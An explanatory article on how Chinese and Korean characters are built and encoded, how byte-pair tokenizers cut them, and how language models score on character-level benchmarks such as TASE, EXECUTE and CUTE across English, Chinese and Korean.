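# Character-level failures of language models in Chinese and Korean

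## How Chinese and Korean characters are built and how computers encode them

Chinese and Korean characters are made of smaller parts. The Chinese character 究 ("investigate") consists of 穴 above 九, and the Korean character 둘 ("two") has three letters arranged in a square. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write both languages fluently but still get these parts wrong. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests in English, Chinese and Korean, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, to split 究 into its parts. The model answered 小 and 糸, neither of which is in the character. Claude Sonnet 4, released three months later, answered correctly.

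This mistake would be strange for a person, because writing 究 by hand means drawing 穴 and 九. A language model has never drawn a character, and understanding what a text means does not seem to teach it how the characters are built. Chinese internet users sometimes pull characters apart as a joke, so that 行吧 ("okay then") becomes 彳亍口巴. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *CNeo-Bench*, a test of Chinese slang, that DeepSeek-V3.2 could correctly explain this expression as 行吧 with its characters taken apart. But when they asked it for the original characters, it gave a paraphrase, even though it could identify them when explaining the expression. They ran the model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the example shows only its first attempt.

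### The layers of each script

English is the easy case. Letters form words, and spaces separate the words.

Chinese has more layers. The smallest unit is the stroke, a single line of the pen. Strokes form components, the graphic parts that recur across characters, and components form characters. A word is usually one or two characters long (老师, "teacher", has two), and because Chinese puts no spaces between words, readers have to find the boundaries themselves. In *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024) collected 14,648 characters and counted between 1 and 39 strokes in each, with an average of about 11.5.

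Korean looks similar to Chinese on the page but works differently. Its script, Hangul, is an alphabet whose letters, called jamo, stand for consonants and vowels. Writers group jamo into square syllable blocks instead of setting them in a row as in English. Spaces separate groups of blocks, and a group is often more than a word in the English sense. *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words* (Shin and Kaneko, 2024) gives the example 당신에게, "to you", in which 당신 is "you" and 에게 is "to". *An Empirical Study of Tokenization Strategies for Various Korean NLP Tasks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares jamo to atoms and blocks to molecules. Its sample sentence 나랑 쇼핑하자 ("let's go shopping with me") has two spaced words, six blocks and fourteen jamo.

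The amount of language in one character varies widely: an English character is a letter, a Korean one is a whole syllable, and a Chinese one is most of a word. In a set of simple stories that Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) translated from English for *EXECUTE*, the average word had about 4 characters in English, 3.4 in Korean and 1.5 in Chinese.

### Chinese characters and the need for a lookup table

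Many Chinese characters combine a part that hints at the meaning with a part that hints at the sound. Wu and colleagues give the example of 花 (*huā*, "flower"), which has 艹, a marker for plants, above 化 (*huà*, "change"), which hints at the sound. A reader who has never seen 花 can guess that it names a plant and sounds roughly like *huà*. Shin and Kaneko contrast Korean letters, which stand for sounds, with the parts of Chinese characters, which they describe as standing for meanings. Their description fits 艹, but it is wrong for parts that indicate sound, such as the 化 in 花.

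The position of a character's parts also matters. 木 ("tree") above 口 ("mouth") makes 杏 ("apricot"), while 口 above 木 makes 呆 ("dull"). Unicode, the international standard that assigns a number to every character, therefore includes a small set of signs for layout. The sign ⿰ means that the first part is to the left of the second, so ⿰日免 describes 晚 ("evening"), which has 日 ("sun") to the left of 免 ("avoid"). Similarly, ⿱ means that the first part is above the second, so ⿱艹化 describes 花. Software does not normally assemble these descriptions into characters, and no standard specifies which description of a character is correct.

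Much of the literature calls all such parts "radicals", but strictly the radical is only the component under which a dictionary files the character. The classic list, in the Kangxi Dictionary of 1716, has 214 radicals. Dictionaries file 晚 under 日, and 免 is not on the list. Yet Edman and colleagues use "Kangxi radicals" for both halves of 晚, and Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that they call any large component a radical. A score for "radical recognition" therefore normally covers all the parts of a character, not just its dictionary radical.

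A computer cannot calculate the parts of 晚, 日 and 免, from the character's Unicode number, which is 665A in hexadecimal (the base-16 notation that programmers use). The number is weakly related to the radical, 日, because Unicode arranges its main block of Chinese characters in dictionary order, and 晚 sits in a long run of characters under 日. The number is unrelated to 免. To look up a character's parts, a program needs a table that someone has compiled character by character.

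Building a table of characters' components takes a lot of manual work. Wu and colleagues began with a commercial program that segments characters automatically. They then repaired more than 1,000 entries with missing or wrong components and changed another 500 where the program had split characters into meaningless strokes. Four native speakers reviewed the whole set and corrected about 2% of it. Some components have no Unicode number of their own, so nobody can type them and the table has to describe them by their strokes.

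Even a careful decomposition table depends on choices about how far to split a character. 花 splits into 艹 and 化, but 化 splits again into 亻 and 匕, so 花 can have two parts or three. Wu and colleagues stop at the first level, and they leave 八 ("eight") whole although its two strokes could be separated. An older public dataset gives several decompositions for the same character and cites no authority for any of them. In *TASE*, Zhao and colleagues keep up to four valid decompositions per character and accept any of them. This seems fairer than using a single reference answer, which can mark a model wrong on 花 for also splitting 化.

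### Korean blocks as arithmetic

Korean doesn't have these problems. Stratos (2017) notes in *A Sub-Character Architecture for Korean Language Processing* that a short calculation recovers the jamo of every possible Korean block, whereas Chinese decomposition depends on an incomplete dictionary.

Each block has three positions. The first holds an initial consonant, of which there are 19. The second holds one of 21 vowels. The third holds a final consonant or consonant cluster, or nothing at all, which makes 28 options. Unicode includes every combination, 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 blocks, including many that no Korean word uses, and it numbers them in strict order. If each position counts from zero, the number of a block (its code point) is:

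code point = 0xAC00 + (initial × 21 + vowel) × 28 + final

The Korean syllable blocks begin at 0xAC00, which is 44,032 in decimal (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number). In the block 둘, the initial ㄷ (*d*) has index 3, the vowel ㅜ (*u*) has index 13, and the final ㄹ (*l*) has index 8.

- 3 × 21 + 13 = 76
- 76 × 28 + 8 = 2,136
- 44,032 + 2,136 = 46,168, which is B458 in hexadecimal

The code point for 둘, 46,168, is written U+B458. Stratos gives the reverse calculation, which recovers the three indices from the code point. Subtracting 44,032 from 46,168 leaves 2,136. Dividing 2,136 by 588 (21 × 28) gives 3 with a remainder of 372, and dividing 372 by 28 gives 13 with a remainder of 8. The indices are therefore 3, 13 and 8.

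By convention, the formula treats the doubled consonant ㅆ as one jamo, although it looks like two ㅅ side by side, so a test has to choose one reading. ㅆ also shows why the letters inside a block matter. Stratos points out that ㅆ at the bottom of a block is a strong sign of the past tense, as in 갔다 ("went"), 왔다 ("came") and 했다 ("did").

A program of a few lines can use the formula to find every letter without error. In 2024, Shin and Kaneko asked GPT-4 which blocks of the greeting 안녕하세요 반갑습니다 ("hello, nice to meet you") contain the letter ㄴ (*n*). The right answer is 안, 녕, 반 and 니, but GPT-4 gave 안, 반, 갑 and 습. It found the two blocks with ㄴ at the bottom, missed the two with ㄴ at the top, and added two that have no ㄴ. One greeting is too little evidence for a theory, but these phrases are among the most common in Korean, and any Korean child who can read would answer correctly.

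### From characters to bytes to tokens

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual scheme for turning code points into bytes, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and three for a Korean block or a common Chinese character. For example, it encodes 둘 as EB 91 98 in hexadecimal.

The three UTF-8 bytes of a Korean block do not correspond to its three jamo, because UTF-8 splits the code point's binary form at fixed positions, regardless of the 21s and 28s in the formula. For example, 둘 is EB 91 98 and 굴 ("oyster") is EA B5 B4, so all three bytes differ even though only the first consonant has changed. The jamo can still be recovered by decoding the bytes into the code point and then doing the division. The components of a Chinese character cannot be recovered this way. 晚 is E6 99 9A, and those bytes contain no information about its component 免 because the code point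 contains none.

Language models usually read and write text in units called tokens rather than in single bytes. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word, a single character or only some of a character's bytes. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, which typically contains the sequences that appeared most often in a large sample of text. For each number it receives, the model looks up a set of values that it learned in training, and all its later computation starts from those values.

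Suppose 둘 is item 48,210 on the tokenizer's list (an invented figure). That number contains no information about the letters ㄷ, ㅜ and ㄹ. Unicode's formula can't recover them, because the tokenizer numbers its items differently. The model also receives no shapes unless the user attaches an image. In text, it receives 究 as one, two or three numbers, with nothing to show that the character is made of 穴 over 九.

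English words are tokenized in the same way, and the token for a common word doesn't directly show its letters. Models still have difficulty with tasks such as counting letters, which *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) attributes to tokenization. In *TASE*, Zhao and colleagues refer to the "tokenizer blindness" hypothesis, which holds that models fail at such tasks because tokens hide the form of the text.

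The idea is plausible but incomplete. The model may have learned which parts make up a character from dictionaries, textbooks and lessons for foreign learners, which explain this in words. Claude Sonnet 4 received 究 as numbers, just as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, yet Sonnet 4 gave the right parts.

### Character-level and sub-character tasks

Tests of these abilities use two kinds of task. Character-level tasks involve whole characters, such as deleting one, swapping two, or saying whether a word contains a given one. Sub-character tasks involve the parts of a character, such as listing the components of 晚 or the jamo of 둘. A model can be good at moving 둘 around in a sentence but very bad at listing its jamo.

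Edman and colleagues test characters and their parts separately. Their character-level tasks use Unicode characters as the unit in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the Chinese counterpart of deleting every *e* from *there* is deleting a whole character from a word. In their sub-character tasks, a model must break a character into parts, build one from parts, or say whether one contains a given part. These tasks cover the same three languages but not English, which has no unit smaller than the letter to test.

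*TASE* matches units across the languages differently. In its "token awareness" tasks, an English word corresponds to a Chinese character and a Korean block. ("Token" here means a word or a character, not a tokenizer's token.) One of its "structural understanding" tasks is counting parts, where English letters correspond to Chinese components and Korean jamo.

| Kind of task | English unit | Chinese unit | Korean unit |
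|---|---|---|---|
| *EXECUTE*, character-level | letter | character | syllable block |
| *EXECUTE*, sub-character | none | component | jamo |
| *TASE*, "token awareness" | word | character | syllable block |
| *TASE*, counting parts | letter | component | jamo |

The English letter thus has two Chinese counterparts, the character and the component, which differ greatly in difficulty. *EXECUTE* pairs asking whether *there* contains a *c* with asking whether a Chinese word contains a certain character, which is often a token of its own. *TASE* pairs counting the letter *i* in "bursitis incendiary individualistic" with counting how often 合 occurs inside the characters 盒答鸽拿操 (it is in the first four). Both pairings are defensible, but a claim that models do better or worse in Chinese than in English means little unless the reader knows which pairing was used. Shin and Kaneko tested Korean at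 both levels but did not test the components of Chinese characters, so their Chinese scores do not measure whether a model can find the 日 in 晚.

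## How tokenizers cut Chinese and Korean text

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Because BPE considers only frequency, a common character usually becomes a single token and a rare one stays in pieces, regardless of its components or jamo.

### Building a vocabulary from sixteen words

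Suppose a sample of text has sixteen words: *tea* six times, 茶 ("tea") five times, 둘 ("two") three times and 茎 ("stem") twice. The starting vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes. The English word has one byte per letter, and each of the other words is a single character of three bytes:

- 茶 is E8 8C B6
- 茎 is E8 8C 8E
- 둘 is EB 91 98

A program counts every pair of neighbouring bytes inside the words. The most common pair is E8 followed by 8C, with seven occurrences, because the bytes of both 茶 and 茎 begin with it. The program adds this pair to the vocabulary as a new token, replaces the pair with that token throughout the sample, and counts again. When two pairs tie, it takes the one that comes first in the word.

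| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E8 + 8C | 7 | the first two bytes of 茶 and 茎 |
| 2 | t + e | 6 | te |
| 3 | te + a | 6 | tea |
| 4 | E8 8C + B6 | 5 | 茶 |
| 5 | EB + 91 | 3 | the first two bytes of 둘 |

If training stops after these five merges, the vocabulary has 261 entries. *Tea* and 茶 are one token each, but 茎 is two (E8 8C and 8E), and so is 둘 (EB 91 and 98). A sixth merge would have made 둘 one token.

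The tokenizer cuts new text by breaking it into bytes and applying the same merges in the same order. The character 茅 ("thatch grass") is not in the sample, but a merge joins the first two of its bytes, E8 8C 85, so it becomes the two tokens E8 8C and 85.

The token *te* stays on the list although it is no longer used in any word in the sample. Real vocabularies have many such leftovers. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) identifies these intermediate steps as the source of many tokens that hold only part of a character and hardly appear in training.

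Real tokenizers also prepare the text before merging. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes the stages in the tokenizers of Qwen3, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The tokenizer picks out special markers, may rewrite some characters in a standard form, and cuts the text into pieces such as words, numbers and punctuation. It then merges only within each piece. In Korean, a piece is roughly the text between two spaces. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a piece can be a whole clause, and BPE can merge any neighbouring characters in it.

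Unicode lets a file store the Korean syllable 둘 either as one block or as three joining letters, called jamo. The rewriting step in Qwen3's tokenizer puts text into a standard form that combines these jamo into the block before merging starts, so the separate letters are lost even when the file spells them out.

### Byte-level BPE and byte fallback

The example above uses byte-level BPE, in which merging starts from bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare et al., 2025) lists OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models and Llama 3 among the models that use it.

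The same list puts Llama 1 and 2, Mistral's early models and Google's Gemma 1 to 3 under byte fallback. These tokenizers start merging from whole characters, so every ordinary token is valid text. The vocabulary also has a token for each single byte, but the tokenizer uses these byte tokens only for characters missing from its vocabulary and never merges them. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) compares a character written in byte tokens to a boundary that no merge can cross.

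Byte fallback either keeps a rare character such as 茎 whole or splits it into exactly three tokens, one for each byte (E8, 8C and 8E). Byte-level BPE can also split it into two tokens, one of which is a fragment shared with dozens of other characters.

A tokenizer with a small vocabulary often falls back to single bytes. *Bit-level BPE* (Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki, 2025) tested Llama 2's 32,000-entry tokenizer on translation training data. Single bytes made up 48.8% of the tokens in the English–Chinese set and 52% in the Japanese–Korean set. The share of characters that fell back was smaller, because a character split into bytes takes three tokens and any other character takes at most one.

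### Merged, whole or split

A Chinese or Korean character can therefore reach the model in three ways.

A Chinese character often shares a token with its neighbours when the tokenizer was trained on plenty of Chinese text. In *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, Kim and Jung (2026) trained a byte-level tokenizer on a mix that was 45% Chinese and 45% English. Its vocabulary had 49,147 entries containing Chinese characters, but only 5,490 characters had an entry to themselves, so most of the entries must be longer strings. If 老师 ("teacher") is one token, the model receives a single number that doesn't show that the word has two characters or that the second is 师, just as the token for a whole English word doesn't show its letters.

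A character may also have its own token. The model can then count, copy or delete it as it would a short English word, but the token doesn't show the character's components or jamo.

A tokenizer can also split a character into byte fragments. The text then has more tokens than characters, and the model has to learn which two or three tokens form a character before it can count characters. The fragments give the model information below the character level, but they are parts of the character's numeric code and were not designed to match parts of its written form.

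Character-level and sub-character tasks have different obstacles. Having one token per character is most convenient for swapping two characters in a sentence, but it doesn't help with listing the parts of 晚.

### What a byte fragment contains

Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, points out that UTF-8 uses eight of a three-byte character's 24 bits to mark where characters begin and continue, and that the first byte carries only four bits of the code point. The other two bytes carry six each. The first byte therefore narrows the character to 4,096 candidates, and the first two bytes narrow it to 64 consecutive characters in Unicode. Whether those 64 have anything else in common depends on how Unicode arranged the script.

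Chinese characters that share their first two bytes in UTF-8 often share a radical too, because Unicode follows the order of dictionaries. For example, the bytes E8 8C begin every character from U+8300 to U+833F, a range within a long run of characters under the grass radical, 艹, that includes 茶 and 茎. GPT-4's tokenizer has no token for either character, so it writes each as token 91,994, which stands for E8 8C, followed by a token for the last byte, and the shared token is an unintended clue to their shared radical.

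Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, measured how often Chinese characters that begin with the same bytes or the same token also share a radical. Two characters picked at random have the same radical about 2% of the time. The figure rises to 84% for characters that begin with the same two bytes and 70% for those that begin with the same GPT-4 token.

The tokens do worse than the bytes because some first tokens are only one byte long. For example, 骆 ("camel") and 驮 ("a pack animal's load") both contain 马, "horse". GPT-4's tokenizer has a token for the first two bytes of 驮 but cuts 骆 into three single bytes, so the two characters start with different tokens. But 骆 starts with the same token as 鞘 ("sheath"), whose radical is 革, "leather". Haslett found that coincidences like this one mislead GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.

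Larger vocabularies change which characters share tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token for 茶 but still splits 茎, so the two characters no longer share a token that could hint at their common radical, 艹.

Korean fragments are harder to interpret. The bytes EB 91, with which 둘 begins, cover the 64 blocks from U+B440 to U+B47F. Running the numbering formula backwards gives the jamo of the first and last block, and the range turns out to contain the initial consonant ㄷ with

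- the vowel ㅛ and the last 16 of the 28 possible endings
- the vowel ㅜ and all 28 endings
- the vowel ㅝ and the first 20 endings.

UTF-8 starts a new two-byte prefix every 64 syllables, but the vowel changes every 28, so a prefix boundary can fall partway through a run of syllables with the same vowel. The plain syllable 됴 (ㄷ and ㅛ with no final consonant) has the previous prefix, EB 90.

The fragment is partly informative, because all 64 blocks that share it begin with ㄷ. A model that had learned this could answer a question about the first letter of 둘 from the fragment alone. But the fragment does not correspond to ㄷ, because the 588 blocks that begin with ㄷ are spread over ten different prefixes. It does not correspond to 두 either, because some of its 64 blocks have the vowel ㅛ or ㅝ instead of ㅜ.

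Other prefixes cover blocks that begin with two different consonants. 니 and 다, the last two blocks of the greeting 반갑습니다, both begin with EB 8B but have no letter in common. A block's bytes also don't link it to its letters when they are encoded separately. 하 and 한 both begin with ED 95, but the free-standing letter ㅎ is E3 85 8E, which shares no bytes with either block.

### How often tokenizers split characters

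Haslett ran the 4,895 characters of a Chinese lexical database through three tokenizers. GPT-4's split 89% of them, Llama 3's 64% and GPT-4o's 57%. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 entries, twice as many as GPT-4's. Qwen's tokenizer, which Alibaba built with Chinese in mind, very rarely splits a character.

These percentages count every character on the list once, however rare it is. Ordinary text consists mostly of common characters, which are split much less often. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) gives token counts, checked in April 2026, for 我想买一张去东京的火车票。 ("I want to buy a train ticket to Tokyo."), which has 13 characters including the full stop. GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits nine out of ten characters on Haslett's list, used only 15 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6's used 14. GPT-5's used 12, so it must have merged at least one pair of characters.

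GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, o200k_base, so Haslett's 57% applies to it too. In October 2026, Kim and Jung examined this vocabulary and two others. They counted the characters that have their own token and measured how many characters in a set of translated Chinese, Japanese and Korean sentences were split into three or more pieces. The table's percentages of Korean blocks are their counts divided by the 11,172 Korean blocks in Unicode.

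| Tokenizer | Chinese characters with their own token | Korean blocks with their own token | Characters in running text cut into three or more pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| o200k_base (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 2,527 | 700 (6%) | 0.08% |
| Tekken (Mistral NeMo) | 1,599 | 832 (7%) | 0.20% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8,804 | 2,512 (22%) | 0.52% |

By this count, o200k_base has no single token for 94% of Korean blocks, but many of those blocks don't appear in any Korean word. The last column is a better guide to everyday text, though it leaves out characters cut in two. In the tokenizers that Kim and Jung trained, most characters without their own token were cut in two.

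The mix of languages in a tokenizer's training text strongly affects how it cuts characters. Kim and Jung imitated GPT-4o's tokenizer using a mix that other researchers had inferred from its vocabulary, with 43% English and about 1% each of Chinese and Korean. This tokenizer cut 0.28% of the characters in Korean sentences into three or more pieces, and 0.03% of those in simplified Chinese sentences. They also trained tokenizers on a mix with 45% Chinese and only 0.2% Korean. The one with a vocabulary about the size of Qwen's cut 1.26% of Korean characters into three or more pieces, and the one with only 32,000 entries cut 10.7%. Both left Chinese characters almost untouched.

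### Tokens per word

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is the usual measure of how finely a tokenizer cuts a language. A fertility of 1 means that every word is a single token.

*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured fertility and five related quantities for 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. English needed 1.4 to 1.7 tokens per word. Korean needed 2 to 4 with the tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, but 8 or 9 with those of GPT-2 and Falcon, which break most syllable blocks into bytes.

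Fertility, the number of tokens per word, makes little sense for Chinese because *TokLens* counts whatever stands between two spaces as a word, and in Chinese that can be a sentence. The toolkit therefore also compares each language's tokens per character with English's. GPT-2's tokenizer used 6.6 times as many tokens per character for Chinese as for English, and 7.9 times as many for Korean. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer used 2.1 and 2.8 times as many.

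Tokens per character is a poor measure for comparing Chinese with English because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter. An English token covers about five letters on average, but five Chinese characters may be three words. According to Chiu, Mistral NeMo's tokenizer uses 2.9 times as many tokens per character for Chinese as for English. When Kim and Jung compared sentences with the same meaning, the ratio of Chinese to English tokens was only 1.4 for this tokenizer and 1.0 for Qwen 2.5's.

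Chiu found no sign that models with better tokenizers perform better in English. Across 22 models, none of the correlations between tokenizer measures and benchmark scores remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The strongest was −0.38, between fertility and a test of knowledge and reasoning. English fertility hardly varies between tokenizers, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

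The relation was clearer across languages. Chiu compared the scores of seven models in eleven languages on MMLU-ProX, a translated test of the same sort. After controlling for model size, scores rose with the share of words the tokenizer keeps whole (correlation 0.48) and fell with fertility (−0.36). In the Qwen2.5 family, whose five model sizes share a tokenizer, languages with more words kept whole also gained more from a larger model.

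But developers usually had a lot of text in the languages whose words stay mostly whole, and more text alone would raise the scores. When Chiu controlled for the amount of text, using the number of Wikipedia articles as a stand-in, the correlation with the gain from size fell from 0.91 to 0.78. Wikipedia is a rough guide to a model's training data, so that data may still explain part of the remaining correlation.

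The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and the easiest way to lower fertility is to merge more characters into each token. Neither measure directly shows whether a model can find the ㄹ in 둘, and a tokenizer can do very well on both while making it harder for a model to identify where one character ends and the next begins.

### One character, several cuts

A tokenizer does not always cut the same character the same way. Firestone and colleagues include a proof that cutting a whole text can give different tokens from cutting its parts separately and joining the results. In Zhang and Cao's English example, adding *line* to a text that ends in *pipe* changes its last token, because *pipeline* has its own token.

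The same Chinese character can be encoded differently depending on the text around it. For example, 师 may have its own token when it stands alone, while 老师 ("teacher") is a single token. A model must learn from its training text that the token for 老师 contains 师. In Korean, the same syllable block can also have one token ID at the start of a space-separated group and another in the middle, because many tokenizers attach a space to the token after it.

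Byte-level BPE can also split a character that has a perfectly good token. Go back to the sixteen-word vocabulary and suppose that the program had also learned to merge B6 with E5, before it learned to complete 茶. On its own, 茶 is still one token. In 茶叶 ("tea leaves"), the next character begins with E5:

- 茶叶 in bytes is E8 8C B6 E5 8F B6.
- The earlier merges produce E8 8C and B6 E5.
- The B6 that 茶 needs is now taken, so the merge that would complete it cannot apply.

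The result is E8 8C, B6 E5, 8F and B6. The second token holds the end of one character and the beginning of another.

*Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) cites a count of 874 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that cross a character boundary. But the effect on Chinese and Korean seems small. The ordinary byte-level tokenizers that Kim and Jung trained split between 0.1% and 0.7% of the characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean sentences into pieces even though the vocabulary had a token for the whole character.

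### Why models can write invalid text

A model writes text one token at a time. To write 둘 with the vocabulary above, it has to produce the token EB 91 and then the token 98. If it produces EB 91 and then *tea*, the output is not valid UTF-8, and most software shows a replacement sign such as � where the character should be.

Firestone and colleagues prove that if a vocabulary contains even one token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself, some sequence of its tokens is also invalid, because that token alone counts as a sequence. Byte fallback does not prevent this, since its single-byte tokens are incomplete characters too. The theorem does not establish how often a trained model produces invalid sequences.

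Correct output can also look broken. A chat program that displays each token as it arrives will try to show the bytes EB 91 before the model has generated 98. Firestone and colleagues found this bug in several widely used programs for running language models. Programs can fix it by waiting until the character is complete before displaying it.

Small models do produce invalid output. The 2025 study *Bit-level BPE* trained translation models of 65 million parameters with Llama 2's tokenizer and tested each on 5,000 sentences. In translation from Japanese to Korean, 1,522 outputs were invalid. From English to Chinese, only 33 were invalid, but another 3,156 were empty.

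In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) tracked how a 355-million-parameter model learned as they trained it on 80 billion tokens, 30% each Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 10% English. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 entries, with byte fallback, so it had to write many characters byte by byte. At 420 points in training, they gave the model the first two bytes of a character with no other context and checked whether it continued with valid UTF-8, giving partial credit for incomplete characters.

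In this artificial test, perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, while the validity score took 4.2 billion. A developer who watched only perplexity would have thought the model ready after half the training it needed. When the researchers put a sentence before the unfinished character, validity levelled off first.

The finished model can produce valid text but still write the wrong character. Given a sentence as context, it completed the intended character in 60.3% of trials. In 51 cases, it wrote other bytes even though it gave the correct ones a higher overall probability. What it wrote in these cases depended only on the preceding byte; after EC, the first byte of 4,096 Korean syllable blocks, it always wrote 97.

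The same researchers gave the test to ten published models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Qwen-3.5 9B wrote strictly valid text in 89.8% of trials, compared with 39.8% for the small model. But when there was a right answer, Qwen-3.5 9B completed the intended character in 0.5% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the small model. Moon, Oba and colleagues attribute this to how often each model writes characters in bytes. A model with a small vocabulary does so constantly, while Qwen has whole tokens for nearly all characters and seldom has to produce their individual bytes.

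## What happens when the same tests are given in English, Chinese and Korean

Two benchmarks (published sets of test questions) from 2025 disagree about which language gives models the most trouble with characters. On *TASE*, most models do best in English. On *EXECUTE*, most do worse in English than in Chinese or Korean. The choice of models doesn't explain this, because Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B took both tests:

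| Model and test | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, *EXECUTE* | 77.3% | 83.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, *TASE* | 22.4% | 14.3% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, *EXECUTE* | 75.2% | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, *TASE* | 27.7% | 7.0% | 10.8% |

*TASE* is much harder, which explains its lower scores but not why the languages rank in a different order. The order changes mostly because the benchmarks use different units for English.

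### The first comparisons, in 2024

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on fourteen small tasks in English. In some tasks the model spells out a word, puts a spelled-out word back together, or says whether a word contains a given letter. In others it inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps letters. Most letter tasks have a matching task that uses the words of a sentence instead. For example, deleting every *e* from *there* is matched with deleting every *the* from *the sky is blue*. The word tasks serve as a control. If a model deletes words correctly but fails to delete letters, it has understood the instruction and its difficulty is with the letters.

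The models spelled common words almost perfectly but edited them badly. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere, scored 72.8 points lower on inserting letters than on inserting words. Edman and colleagues also tested random strings of consonants such as *fxqg*, which tokenizers split into smaller pieces than they do real words. The models did at least as well on these strings as on real words in every letter task except putting spelled-out strings back together, where they sometimes produced a real word instead (*c q n r w* became *conquer*).

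In the same year, Shin and Kaneko compared how well GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral 7B handle letters and words, using 100 prompts per task. They scored most tasks by F-score, a number from 0 to 1 that falls both when a model gives wrong answers and when it misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.99 at replacing words and 0.56 at replacing letters. People scored at least 0.97 on every task.

Shin and Kaneko then gave five of the tasks to three of the models in Chinese, Korean and Japanese. GPT-4 counted characters correctly in 70% of the Chinese prompts, 59% of the English ones and 49% of the Korean ones. Its accuracy was 27% when it had to count the letters inside Korean syllable blocks. They wrote that the models did slightly better in Chinese than in English across all models and tasks, but in their table Chinese is ahead in 12 of the 15 pairs of scores. Korean is behind English in 14.

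They suggested that Chinese is easier because a character is often a whole word, so the model doesn't have to work with characters and words separately. They also pointed out that finding the words that contain a given character is very simple in Chinese, where the word often is the character, while in English it requires looking inside each word. The English version of this task is therefore harder even though the instructions are the same, and the larger benchmarks of 2025 also differ in difficulty between languages.

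### How *EXECUTE* and *TASE* work

*EXECUTE* extends *CUTE* to eight languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian. Edman and colleagues dropped *CUTE*'s two tasks on similarity between words, which left twelve. They took 5,000 simple English stories, translated them with Google Translate, and had fluent speakers check that most translations kept their meaning and grammar. A program then divided the Chinese and Japanese text into words. The instructions are in English for every language, but the four worked examples are in the language being tested. They tested eleven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

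*TASE* has ten tasks in three languages. Five of them treat an English word, a Chinese character or a Korean block as a single item. The model has to:

- count how often an item occurs in a text
- count the items in a text, or write a text with an exact number of them
- find the one item that differs between two shuffled lists
- sort three texts by length
- reorder a text so that no item keeps an old neighbour.

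The other five concern what is inside the item. The model counts parts, combines or splits them, recognises characters drawn as grids of dots, solves riddles about how words are written, and restores text in which look-alike symbols have replaced the original ones.

A program generated nearly all of the 35,927 questions, and only the English and Chinese riddles come from public collections. Zhao and colleagues wrote the instructions in the language of the test and gave no worked examples. Models had to mark their final answer in a set format, and unmarked answers counted as wrong. For comparison, the researchers gave 200 questions from each task to three university-educated native speakers of each language.

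Humans averaged 89.2%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 65.6%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 27.4%. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. They had particular difficulty with length. On average, they could count or write texts of fewer than ten items more than 60% of the time. For texts of over 75 items, they counted correctly less than 20% of the time and wrote the right length less than 10% of the time. The exception was o3, which stayed between 80% and 100% up to about 250 items.

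o3 scored 86.7% in English, 69.1% in Chinese and 67.8% in Korean. The native speakers scored 91.5%, 87.5% and 91.7%. o3 trailed them by about 5 points in English, but by 18 in Chinese and 24 in Korean.

### An English letter has no single counterpart

The clearest contrast in *EXECUTE* is in the four tasks that edit characters. Edman and colleagues report these scores for Qwen 2.5 32B:

| Edit | English letters | Chinese characters | Korean blocks |
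|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 15.9% | 95.4% | 69.7% |
| Delete | 70.5% | 97.3% | 64.1% |
| Replace | 52.1% | 94.6% | 67.6% |
| Swap | 11.5% | 92.0% | 58.1% |

This model nearly always succeeds at inserting a Chinese character and nearly always fails at inserting an English letter. Tokens are a large part of the reason. Across the tokenizers of the models tested, one token held an average of 3.05 English letters but only 1.20 Chinese characters. To add a *b* after every *e* in *there*, a model has to identify both *e*s and their positions within the token for *there*, then write *thebreb* in quite different tokens. A Chinese character is often a single token, so the model only has to put one token after another. That resembles inserting a word into an English sentence, which Qwen 2.5 32B did correctly 97.6% of the time.

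Apart from tokens, the Chinese version is also easier because its words are short. The average Chinese word in the stories has 1.5 characters, and swapping the characters of a two-character word reverses it. *CUTE* required English words to have at least three letters, but Edman and colleagues dropped this minimum for Chinese, Japanese and Korean because it would have excluded too many words. Chinese words also almost never repeat a character, so the model rarely has to make the same edit twice, as it does with the two *e*s in *there*.

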